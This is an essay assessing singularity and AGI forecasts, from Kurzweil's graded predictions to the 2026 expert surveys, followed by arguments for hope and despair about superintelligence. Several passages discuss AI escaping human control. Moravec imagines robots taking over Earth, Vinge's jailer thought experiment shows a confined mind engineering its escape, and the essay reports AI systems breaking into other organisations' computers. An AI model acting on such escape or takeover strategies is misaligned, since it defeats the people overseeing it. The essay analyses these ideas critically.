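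Kurzweil's 2029 prediction looks safer under some of his definitions than others. In 1999 he meant a computer that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass a strict version by the end of 2029, with three judges and two-hour interviews. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges in five-minute conversations took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, so Kurzweil has a good chance of winning. His 2024 definition requires a machine to match the top experts in every field. No system does that yet, and three years remain. His 2045 date for the singularity and Moravec's 2050 date for robots that rival human intelligence are too far off to judge.

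### How Kurzweil's smaller predictions scored

Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, also describes 2009 and 2019 in detail, so his predictions can be graded for both years. Kurzweil (2010) graded the 2009 predictions himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. Of 147 predictions, he judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, which makes 86 percent correct or essentially correct. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, notes that people often repeat this figure, including Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil.

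Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, wanted graders with no stake in the result to assess Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes how he split the predictions into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers, who each rated statements in a random order on a five-point scale from true to false. One volunteer rated all 172, and the group made 531 ratings in total. A second group, recruited through a volunteering site called Youtopia, was much harsher, but its grading was neither blinded nor randomised. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages.

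| Grader | Year predicted | Statements | True or nearly true | False or nearly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% (another 12% partly correct) |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil's leniency about dates explains little of the difference. He called predictions essentially correct if they were only a few years away from coming true, and if these are not counted as correct, his score falls only to 78 percent. Armstrong's volunteers were also lenient, accepting anything that had come true by 2011.

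Most of the gap seems to come from how the graders interpreted the predictions. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore small music players as pins. He had also predicted that most portable computers would lack keyboards, and he counted cameras and music players as portable computers. He thought it was enough that some displays that project images onto the eye existed. Armstrong told his volunteers to ask whether a prediction would have been useful to someone planning for the future in 1999. That is the better test, because nobody in 1999 would have taken "embedded in clothing" to mean a phone in a pocket.

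The way Armstrong divided the predictions into statements also affected the score. One passage predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, and a volunteer who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil*, his 2013 post about the results, had marked the first false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore got half the credit for the passage even though the intelligent roads didn't exist. Elsewhere, one failed prediction could make several statements that depended on it false. Another commenter suspected that the graders hadn't heard of some of the newest products. This could be true, but nobody tested it.

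It is hard to say whether 42 percent is a good score. Armstrong and colleagues found it impressive because many of the statements were quite specific. But some were nearly certain to come true, and many depended on Moore's law, so they were likely to be right or wrong together. A fair comparison would need guesses that other people made about the same statements in 1999. One commenter remembered writing such guesses in the margins of the book as a high-school student, but one reader is a small sample.

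Armstrong and colleagues concluded that Kurzweil's model of exponential improvement in computing deserved more trust than his own judgement, since his self-grading showed that he made poor use of feedback. The results for 2019 weaken the case for the model too. All five statements that every volunteer marked false were about lifelike virtual reality, which Kurzweil expected people to use for everything from phone calls to medical examinations. But a commenter who looked at the 2019 predictions thought Kurzweil had done much better on software than on hardware and biology. Carbon nanotube chips showed no sign of arriving, but machine translation and live captioning had recently become good enough for ordinary conversation. Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI for 2029 is mostly about software, so his overall score may understate its chances of coming true.

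### Ninety-five dated predictions

Armstrong and colleagues also examined other people's forecasts of human-level AI. Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, 95 of which gave a date. The dates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years even when those beyond 2100 were excluded. More than a third were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Forecasts that had already failed showed the same pattern as those whose dates had not yet passed.

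Forecasters kept predicting that AI was 20 years away, which suggests that they were choosing dates near enough to be interesting and too far off for anyone to check soon. If they had gradually been learning when AI would come, their dates would have converged and the time remaining would have shrunk as the years went by.

A popular explanation is that people predict AI just in time to save themselves from death. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007. The famous forecasters seem to fit it fairly well. Good would be 84 at the end of his century, Vinge 86 at the end of his range and Kurzweil 81 in 2029. (Vinge died in 2024. Moravec, born in 1948, would have to reach 101 to see 2050.)

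But anyone under about 60 who predicts AI in 20 years will place it within their own lifetime, whatever their motive. Evidence for the law would have to show older forecasters predicting shorter waits than younger ones. Armstrong and colleagues found no evidence that predictors favour dates just before their own deaths. Kurzweil has kept his date of 2029 since he was about 50. Instead of moving it, according to *The Singularity Is Far*, he took hundreds of supplements a day to improve his chances of living to see the singularity.

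The best-known result from this database, that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts', is wrong. Armstrong and Sotala reported it in 2012, and the 2014 paper repeated it. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the spreadsheet had no column for whether the predictor was an expert. The column Armstrong and Sotala used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than, say, a model or an argument. Moravec, Kurzweil and Good therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison.

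When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them, the groups did differ:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

He warned that the data were very sparse. The figures show that people who chose to work on AGI expected it sooner, but they don't show whether these people knew more or chose the work because they were already optimists.

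There are good reasons to expect experts to forecast AGI badly. Psychologists find that expert judgement is good where people repeat similar decisions and quickly learn whether they were right, and AGI forecasters have had neither advantage. Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish "grind", where enough work and money reliably bring results, from "insight", where somebody has to have a new idea. Managers can often predict grind quite well. To show the difficulty of predicting insight, Armstrong and colleagues asked how anyone would predict the date of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and warned that if AI was that kind of problem, its date would be equally hard to predict. Progress in AI has looked more like grind than they feared, which is one reason forecasts based on trends are now worth making.

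### The sceptics' record

The founders of AI research made the first well-known mistaken forecast. They wrote in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College that ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. The forecast was badly wrong, even though Armstrong and colleagues think it was about the most credible one available, because the proposers had built computers and had broken the problem into sensible parts.

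The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, did better. In a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, he predicted that the field's optimism would fade and that computers would have trouble with ambiguous language and context. He was right about both, and for the right reasons. But he also thought that digital computers might be near their limit and that nothing could be done at the time to work directly towards building intelligent ones. Language models, which run on digital computers, now handle ambiguity well.

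In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), Scott Aaronson explained why he wasn't spending his life worrying about a singularity. His main reason was that researchers couldn't yet answer much easier questions that would have to come first. He wrote that theoretical computer scientists get used to stating a problem perfectly clearly and having no idea how to solve it, and that even the greatest mathematicians could say little about how far away a solution was. Pressed for a guess, he put human-level AI "many more centuries or millennia" away, but he allowed for surprises.

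Aaronson's guess that the summit is centuries away doesn't follow from his argument that nobody can see how far away it is. Yudkowsky made a similar point in a comment under the post, saying that Aaronson was mistaking his own ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was difficult. He argued that flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years away or impossible a century before they were achieved, and still did five years before.

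By September 2026 Aaronson had changed his mind. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes him as writing that the singularity "has already started; it’s just wildly unevenly distributed". He no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem. At a dinner on 19 November, someone asked him whether AI was still several years from proving the Riemann hypothesis. He said not to be sure of such things any more, and then woke up to the news of the proof.

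Four days after that dinner, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. On the same day, three computer scientists posted a faster method for finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points, and credited AI with the main ideas. Aaronson (2026) mentions in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that his wife had spent about two years on that problem. Freedom Bunker's *HOLY SH\*T* (2026) reports that on 26 November, three days after those results, Aaronson wrote that the past week was very much how he had always imagined the start of an AI singularity. He hoped that it would stay within "our little corner of the world that involves hard math problems".

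Nobody can strictly score his 2008 guess until human-level AI exists, and he never defined that term. But the guess now looks very poor, and he has dropped it. His new view has weaknesses too. He tests for a singularity by asking whether the news of 2026 would have looked like one in 2006. This test measures how surprising the change is, which is closer to von Neumann's idea than to Vinge's. Mathematics is also unusually easy to check by computer, so it is one of the first fields where AI should excel.

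Another of his claims from 2008 has held up better. He doubted that AI would ever be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs, because any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, only more slowly. He argued that people could therefore still follow history, though perhaps in extreme slow motion. The day after the proofs of Valiant's conjecture came out, he could sketch how they worked. But according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, he does not fully understand a third AI proof, of a conjecture he had helped to formulate, though he thinks it is correct.

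### What AI researchers told AI Impacts

Any individual forecaster can be unlucky or stubborn, so several groups have surveyed many people. AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. Some respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of a milestone. The others gave the chance of reaching it within set numbers of years. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The dates below are therefore the years in which the average curve reaches 50 percent, not the middle respondent's answers.

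| Survey | Respondents | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Machines can take over every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for tasks hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, between the second and third surveys.

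The wording of the questions affected forecasts much more than ChatGPT did. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every job. The forecast dates for these two milestones should therefore be close, but in 2023 they were 69 years apart. One possible reason is that respondents answered questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before the question about all jobs, which may have led them to think of the hardest cases. Respondents also gave later dates when they were given years and asked for probabilities than when they were given probabilities and asked for years.

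This makes it easy to pick a convenient number. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites 2116 as evidence that AI experts are far more cautious than company executives, but the same survey also produced an estimate of 2047.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters about AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

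The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median date, assuming this happens, was 2050, with a 25 percent chance of it happening before 2039 and a 25 percent chance of it happening after 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date can mislead because it leaves out the 20 percent chance that AGI does not come this century. Multiplying the probability for each date by the 80 percent chance that it does gives a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the chance reaches 50 percent only around 2057. These estimates are rough because the medians come from separate questions.

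The same experts expect large effects much sooner. On average they gave a 35 percent chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did, which is roughly what forecasters mean by transformative AI. They evidently think AI could transform the world without outperforming nearly every professional in every office job. Experts and superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's importance since the summer of 2025, and superforecasters had raised theirs by about twice as much.

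An earlier survey by the institute offered only slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. It asked people what share of the panel would later pick each one, but the report at first presented the answers as probabilities. The institute changed the text after readers objected.

### What a panel adds

A single extrapolation depends on one person's choice of trend. In a panel, eccentric choices partly cancel out, and because everyone answers the same written question, a change in the answers over time is informative. Panels also produce probabilities that anyone can later score against what happened. But averaging does not remove mistakes that everyone makes, and the panels have mostly erred in the same direction.

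In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025), and AI did it in July 2025. Experts were closer on this question, but *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well across the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 AI again beat most panelists' short-term expectations, this time on benchmarks.

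In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert saw a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that each carried a $1 million prize. The proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, came about a year after the forecast. An early success doesn't contradict the forecast, but 60 percent spread evenly over 15 years is only 4 percent a year, so the experts were probably expecting a much longer wait.

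The 2026 survey's forecasts may also prove too late. Asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time, the median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. Both groups expected AI to manage tasks of three and a half hours, or slightly less, at that success rate by the end of 2026. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. If this measure has since doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's main one has, it passed eight hours in about October. This is an extrapolation, but it would make the experts' four-year forecast more than three years too late.

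The 2050 forecast could still be right. People who underestimate progress on tests can be right that it takes decades to go from good test results to a system that handles every office job. But 2050 was 24 years away and 2047 was 21, and forecasters have favoured those same distances since the 1950s.

### Why the laboratories expect it sooner

Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI laboratory leaders' statements about imminent superintelligence. Different definitions probably don't explain this disagreement, though they do explain some others like it. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat the best human experts at virtually every task before 2028. This standard requires more ability than the panel's, which was a 90th-percentile professional, yet the date is two decades earlier. The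 panel's conditions on price and commercial availability could account for a few years of the difference.

Financial interest is another explanation for the early forecasts. Laboratory staff often own shares in their employers, and executives have products to sell and funds to raise. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) lists exaggeration to gain funding or relevance as one possibility. Laboratories also attract people who already expect AGI soon, as the 54 percent in Armstrong's revised table suggests. But financial interest can't be the full explanation, because the AI Futures Project doesn't sell AI and its dates are among the earliest.

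Laboratory staff also have information that the panel lacked, because they use models months before the public does and can see how much of their own work AI has taken over. The panel answered in the spring, before the autumn's mathematical proofs and METR's assessment of Anthropic. Still, this information seems likely to shift a forecast by months rather than decades. In November, the AI Futures Project made its forecast about five months earlier, and METR's findings were its most important new evidence. If the panel did the same, its median would still be around 2049 or 2050.

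The rest of the gap probably comes from the feedback loop. The AI Futures Project expects automated research to speed up later progress, so a few more years of progress at the current rate would be enough to bring superintelligence. A date near 2050 is right only if the loop is weak or something outside research, such as slow adoption of AI by companies, holds it back.

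## The singularity as a ground for hope

Forecasters disagree by decades about when superintelligence will arrive. They also disagree about whether to look forward to it, and the hopeful ones hope for different things. I. J. Good wanted a machine that would save humanity from other dangers. Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines, while Moravec was content for machines to replace us. More recently, the heads of two AI companies have predicted cures for diseases and great wealth.

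### Good's claim about survival

Good opened his 1965 paper with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." This claim needs at least four premises:

1. Humanity faces dangers that are likely to destroy it and that people cannot deal with by themselves.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could deal with them.
3. Somebody can build the machine before one of these dangers strikes.
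4. The machine would help, and would not be a greater danger itself.

According to Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the dangers Good had in mind were probably the nuclear arms race, war and pollution. Good's wartime codebreaking had relied on early computers, so he had already seen machines help in a life-threatening emergency. But codebreaking was a problem that people could state precisely and hand to a machine. To prevent a nuclear war, governments would also have to follow the machine's advice.

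In a 1962 book chapter that Barrat quotes, Good predicted that the machines would cause overpopulation, because they would eliminate disease, and unemployment, because they would design efficient robots. He thought the machines would need to make useful political and economic suggestions to compensate for these problems.

Humanity has now survived sixty years, including the rest of the Cold War, without an ultraintelligent machine. This is evidence against the first premise, but it is weaker than it looks, because if humanity had died out, nobody would be here to record it.

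By 1998 Good had turned against the claim. In a biographical note for a computing award, written in the third person, he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and added, "He thinks we are lemmings." Gray (2023), in *The human era is ending*, explains that Good did not expect the machines to be hostile, but thought they would rewrite their own programming, escape human control and perhaps destroy us by accident. The passage from Good's note mentions only competition, but that is enough to undermine the fourth premise, because the rivalry that made such a machine seem necessary for survival in 1965 also makes it hard for anyone to build one carefully.

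Someone who accepts this can still argue that if competition makes the machines inevitable, careful people should build them first. But every competitor can make the same argument, and even the most careful of them may not be careful enough. Yudkowsky once argued this way but later rejected the argument for that reason.

### Yudkowsky's hurry and his change of mind

In November 1996 Yudkowsky, then seventeen, announced his essay *Staring into the Singularity* on a mailing list. The essay offered an interim meaning of life, which Yudkowsky (1996) gave in *Sites* as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

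One of Yudkowsky's reasons for wanting to build a self-improving AI soon was a version of Good's. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) considered nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He wanted the AI to exist before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology. His deadline, which was not a forecast, was 2010, or preferably 2005. He also wrote that supporters should be prepared to oppose or evade regulation of AI. Sixteen years after the later deadline, nobody has the nanotechnological weapons that were supposed to justify the hurry.

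Yudkowsky's other reason was a philosophical argument he made in 1997, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so this possibility can be ignored when deciding what to do. If life does have meaning, people have failed to agree on what it is, so they should build a superintelligence to find out. If the superintelligence then wiped out humanity, either that was the right thing to do or nothing was ever right or wrong.

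The argument overlooks the possibility that things matter and the machine does harm. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that nothing matters, a 25 percent chance that things matter and the machine produces an outcome worth 100, and a 25 percent chance that things matter and it produces an outcome worth −100. The first possibility can be ignored, but the other two cancel, so the expected value of building the machine is zero. The argument therefore depends on how likely a superintelligence is to behave well, and Yudkowsky had simply assumed that it would.

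Bostrom challenged this assumption in emails with Yudkowsky (1998). He pointed out that some very intelligent people are wicked, and that a mind can recognise what is good without wanting to do it. He suggested building strong moral drives into the machine, including a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky replied that people would get the values wrong. A machine with too rigid a definition of "human", for example, might keep people alive for trillions of years and forbid them to change in any way, even to relieve their boredom. He wanted the machine to look for the correct answers itself. He also thought delay would always make things worse.

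Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, recalls that he had long accepted that nanotechnology could destroy humanity, but believed that if people survived long enough to build a superintelligence, it would be too smart to go wrong. He changed his mind in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 designs for an AI and realised what they would have done. He decided that nobody should build a superintelligence without positive knowledge that it was safe.

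Yudkowsky still thought, as he had told Bostrom, that people would probably fail if they tried to write down the right values, but he no longer thought that a machine would discover and follow them unaided. Together these beliefs make a hastily built superintelligence look deadly, and they became the basis of his later pessimism. The Singularity Institute, founded in 2000 to build the AI, also changed its aim. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues give that aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

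### Merging with machines

In Kurzweil's version, people need not fear a superintelligence because they will be part of it. In 2001, he expected that tiny robots in the brain's capillaries would extend human thought by exchanging signals with neurons. In his 2024 book, he expects people to connect the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. He thinks the resulting civilisation would still be human, and that its superhuman members would look after anyone who chose to stay unenhanced.

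This argument needs links between brains and computers to keep up with the computers. Kurzweil's own dates make that doubtful. He expects human-level AI by 2029, so machines at least as capable as people would exist for some years before people were linked to them. If Vinge was right that a runaway takes hours or months, the merger would come too late.

Kurzweil could answer that he expects no such runaway. He puts the singularity in 2045, which leaves people time to adapt, and he considers phones and computers to be extensions of our minds already. The slow timetable is a serious reply, but it makes the hope depend on r, the returns to research effort, which nobody knows well. The point about phones is weaker, because people who consult an AI system do not merge with it any more than patients merge with their doctors.

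The human share of a merged mind would also shrink quickly. Kurzweil thinks biological intelligence is more or less fixed while machine intelligence grows exponentially. If the machine part of someone's mind starts out equal to the brain and doubles every year, the brain supplies about a thousandth of the total after ten years and about a millionth after twenty. It is not obvious why such a mind would still want what the original person wanted.

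Kurzweil's reply relies on a thought experiment. If surgeons replaced a brain bit by bit with artificial parts that worked the same way, there would be no obvious moment at which the person disappeared. Kurzweil concludes that a person is a pattern that can outlast the material it is made of. He admits that copying is harder to accept, since someone who woke up beside a perfect copy would not agree to be destroyed. But the thought experiment shows at most that a machine could carry on an existing mind. In a merger, people add far more than they replace, and the thought experiment gives no reason to think that the small original part would control the much larger addition.

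Being human does not guarantee good behaviour. Kurzweil's confidence that unenhanced people would be looked after is most plausible as a claim about cost, because a civilisation as rich as the one he predicts could support them for almost nothing. People pay to protect some animals they have no use for, but they have also destroyed the habitats of many others that would have been cheap to save, usually without meaning them any harm.

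Kurzweil doesn't treat merger as a complete answer to the dangers. His 2024 book has a chapter on nuclear weapons, engineered viruses, self-replicating nanobots and AI, which he had been arguing about since his exchange with the computer scientist Bill Joy in 2000. He divides the AI danger into deliberate misuse, systems whose designers gave them the wrong goals, and systems that learn different goals from the ones intended. He is cautiously optimistic because he expects AI to strengthen defences as well as attacks, and he thinks the best protection is to improve human institutions and ethics. This is sensible, but it means that people have to work for the good outcome that merger was supposed to bring about by itself.

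### Machines as descendants

In *Mind Children*, Moravec hopes for a future that most people would call a disaster, in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He says that this would not be oblivion. Human beings inherit culture as well as genes, he argues, and more and more of that culture already exists outside their bodies, in libraries and computers. Much of what a person learns is lost at death. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, they can carry on the culture without us and lose less of it.

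In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for *Wired*, Moravec explained to Platt how robots might take over. In his scenario, robots do every job better than people by about 2040, and taxes on robot-run companies support everyone from birth. Some companies move their research into space, where resources are plentiful and there are no regulations. One of them goes out of business and leaves its machines unsupervised. These machines compete with one another, evolve far beyond those on Earth and eventually want the planet for themselves. Moravec did not think humanity would last long after that, but he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

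Moravec rejected Platt's word "demise" and said that the robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. The comparison fails at an important point, because children don't normally cause their parents' deaths. It also assumes that the machines would resemble us in the ways that matter. In Moravec's own story, the machines that take over have won a long competition in space that rewards compactness, efficiency and intelligence, and nothing in the story rewards them for keeping human values.

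Moravec's best reply is that the machines would start from human programming, as a child starts from its parents' DNA, and so would keep many of our priorities. He also expected them to take an interest in us as their ancestors and to recreate our whole civilisation in simulation, down to the atoms. But over enough generations, selection turned small early mammals into whales and bats, which kept very little of their ancestors' way of life. The simulation would also require machines to trace atomic events backwards in time, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

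Whether Moravec's future is a success depends on what someone values. A person who cares about human beings themselves, or about the people now alive, would see it as an existential catastrophe even if the machines flourished for a billion years, while a person who cares about knowledge and intelligence in any form would see it as fulfilling humanity's potential. Bostrom defined existential risk in terms of Earth-originating intelligent life rather than the human species, so under his definition, replacing humans with a good enough successor would not count as an existential catastrophe.

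On a third view, conscious experience is what matters, so the succession would be a success only if the machines were conscious and had lives worth living. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned of a society full of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them, which he compared to a Disneyland without children. Moravec sidestepped the problem by asking how anyone could prove that a robot wasn't conscious if it said it was and behaved as if it were. Gray thinks that consciousness in machines would be no more mysterious than in cats or gorillas. That makes conscious machines possible, but it doesn't show that humanity's successors would be conscious or have lives worth living.

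Moravec's early critics objected on moral grounds. Platt reports that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and that the mathematician Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" about Moravec's ideas. The position still has distinguished defenders, including Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on how machines learn from rewards. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he argued that AI will inevitably succeed humanity and that people should prepare for this without fear. Gray, a present-day critic, notes that thinkers who look forward to superior beings always imagine them as more knowing, never as funnier or more playful, and suspects that these thinkers are admiring inflated versions of themselves.

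Moravec said that the free market would let people choose, because they could decide whether to buy a cleaning robot and later whether to upgrade it. But nobody in his story is asked about the last step. When Platt pressed him about people who didn't want such progress, he said they would get used to it.

### Cures and wealth

Company executives have more conventional hopes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that the takeoff had already started and that intelligence and energy would become abundant in the 2030s. He thought daily life would change less abruptly than the word "singularity" suggests, because people get used to each wonder before the next arrives. He expected AI to start finding new insights in 2026, which it has done in mathematics, and thought robots might do useful physical work in 2027.

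In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, imagined AI more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields, running as millions of copies, and thought it could arrive as early as 2026. He predicted that it would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He did not expect a larger speed-up, because experiments on cells and patients take time no matter how intelligent the AI is.

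Altman and Amodei both assume that people will control the machines, but they want to distribute that control differently. Altman wants to solve the alignment problem first, meaning getting AI systems to reliably pursue what people collectively want in the long term. He would then make superintelligence cheap and spread it widely, so that no person, company or country has too much of it. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in AI and then offer its benefits to other countries that join them. He says he is describing a world in which everything goes right, and he treats the dangers as a separate problem.

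In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky accepts much of this picture of the benefits and still dreams of such a future. But he objects that AI will not be aligned by default, so people who rush for the benefits will get "nothing, and worse than nothing". Altman and Amodei can reply that they also want to deal with the dangers first, and that people need to know what they stand to gain. This is reasonable, but their essays then give more reason to want controllable AI than to expect it. Both men also run companies that compete to build and sell AI, which gives them an interest in believing that control will be solved in time.

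Gray's objection applies particularly to Altman's hope of serving what people collectively want. Gray argues that humanity cannot direct AI because it is not a collective agent, only many people with conflicting purposes. Taken literally, this argument would also imply that governments could not have phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which they did without anyone speaking for humanity. But those chemicals had affordable substitutes, and a country might sacrifice much more by giving up a lead in AI.

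Abundance also has to reach people. In 1995, Platt asked Moravec whether robot-run companies might cheat on the taxes that were supposed to support everybody. Moravec proposed policing the companies and writing antitrust rules into their programs. When Platt called the system fundamentally unstable, Moravec agreed, and said that designing the machines and the laws to control them would be the most important thing humanity ever did. Amodei acknowledged that the present economic system may eventually stop making sense once AI can do nearly everything, but he did not settle on a replacement.

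### Whether to hurry

The hopes differ in what they need from the timetable and from the machines:

| Hope | Does it need an early date? | Does it need machines with good aims? |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Yes, before another catastrophe | Yes, unless people can control them |
| Merger | No, and machines that come too early may leave people behind | Less, if human aims really do govern the merged mind |
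| Succession | No | Not if intelligence alone is what matters; otherwise yes |
| Abundance | Only to help people alive today | Yes, unless people can control them |

People who want to hasten the singularity usually argue that it would rescue people or create abundance. *Why safety is not safe*, an essay from the website LessWrong, makes both arguments. It says that more than fifty million people who might be saved by better technology die every year, and that the present opportunity to develop it may close for good. The essay connects this to the Great Filter, a hypothesized obstacle that stops nearly all life from spreading through space and might still lie ahead of us.

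Suppose that a superintelligence built today has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and that another year's work would reduce this to 18 percent. Building it today gives humanity an 80 percent chance of survival. Waiting gives an 82 percent chance, multiplied by the chance of surviving the year. Building today is therefore better only if other dangers have more than about a 2.4 percent chance of wiping out humanity in that year.

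Fifty million deaths a year are only about 0.6 percent of the world's population, so they change the answer less than one might expect. Even someone who cared only about people now alive, and believed that the machine would end death immediately, should wait a year if that reduced the risk by two percentage points, but should build today if it reduced the risk by only a tenth of a point. Much of the disagreement about speed is therefore about how much safer another year of work would make the machine, which nobody has measured.

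## The singularity as a ground for despair

In 1993, Vinge argued that superhuman minds would arrive within thirty years. He asked whether people could prevent or control them, and mostly answered no. Waiting a year to make a superintelligence safer would be possible only if somebody could make everyone wait, and he thought nobody could. Many later pessimists share his fears about control but think people could still choose not to build the machines.

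### Vinge on inevitability and control

Vinge wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will. He thought work towards it would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that each advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against such machines would ensure that somebody else got them first.

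Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, agreed that superhuman machines were coming, but thought people could use them safely by confining them physically or building rules into them. Vinge answered with a thought experiment in which a person is locked at home by jailers who think a million times more slowly and can exchange only a little data with the prisoner. A year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the jailers. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to lead to escape.

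The example assumes that the jailers act on the advice. If they used you only to prove theorems, and checked each proof by computer, you would have far fewer means of escape, but you would also be far less useful to them. In practice, developers have given AI systems a lot of freedom, and some have broken into other organisations' computers without needing to think a million times faster than their jailers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures of such break-ins by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, all made between July and September 2026. Meta's model got onto the internet because of a configuration error during a security test.

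Vinge thought that built-in rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous version. This argument holds only for safety measures that put a developer at a competitive disadvantage. It doesn't apply to training chatbots on human feedback, which made them easier for developers to control and also much more useful, so companies adopted it eagerly. It applies better to slow testing before each release, which delays sales.

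Vinge feared extinction, but he didn't think it was necessarily the scariest outcome. He asked readers to consider the different ways people treat animals. Superhuman minds might still need components with roughly human ability, and these might be the closest thing to people left. Some would do nothing but process signals. Others might seem quite human, except for a single-minded dedication that in 1993 would have put them in a mental hospital.

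Vinge's one counter to all this was that "we are the initiators." He compared the singularity to an avalanche, which small things can start, and argued that people are free to choose the conditions in which it begins, although he admitted that nobody may know which nudge is the right one. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be a clearly safer route than building AI. By the end of the paper he was sure only that people should consider it and that it might give them more options. One of his reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that people evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human one.

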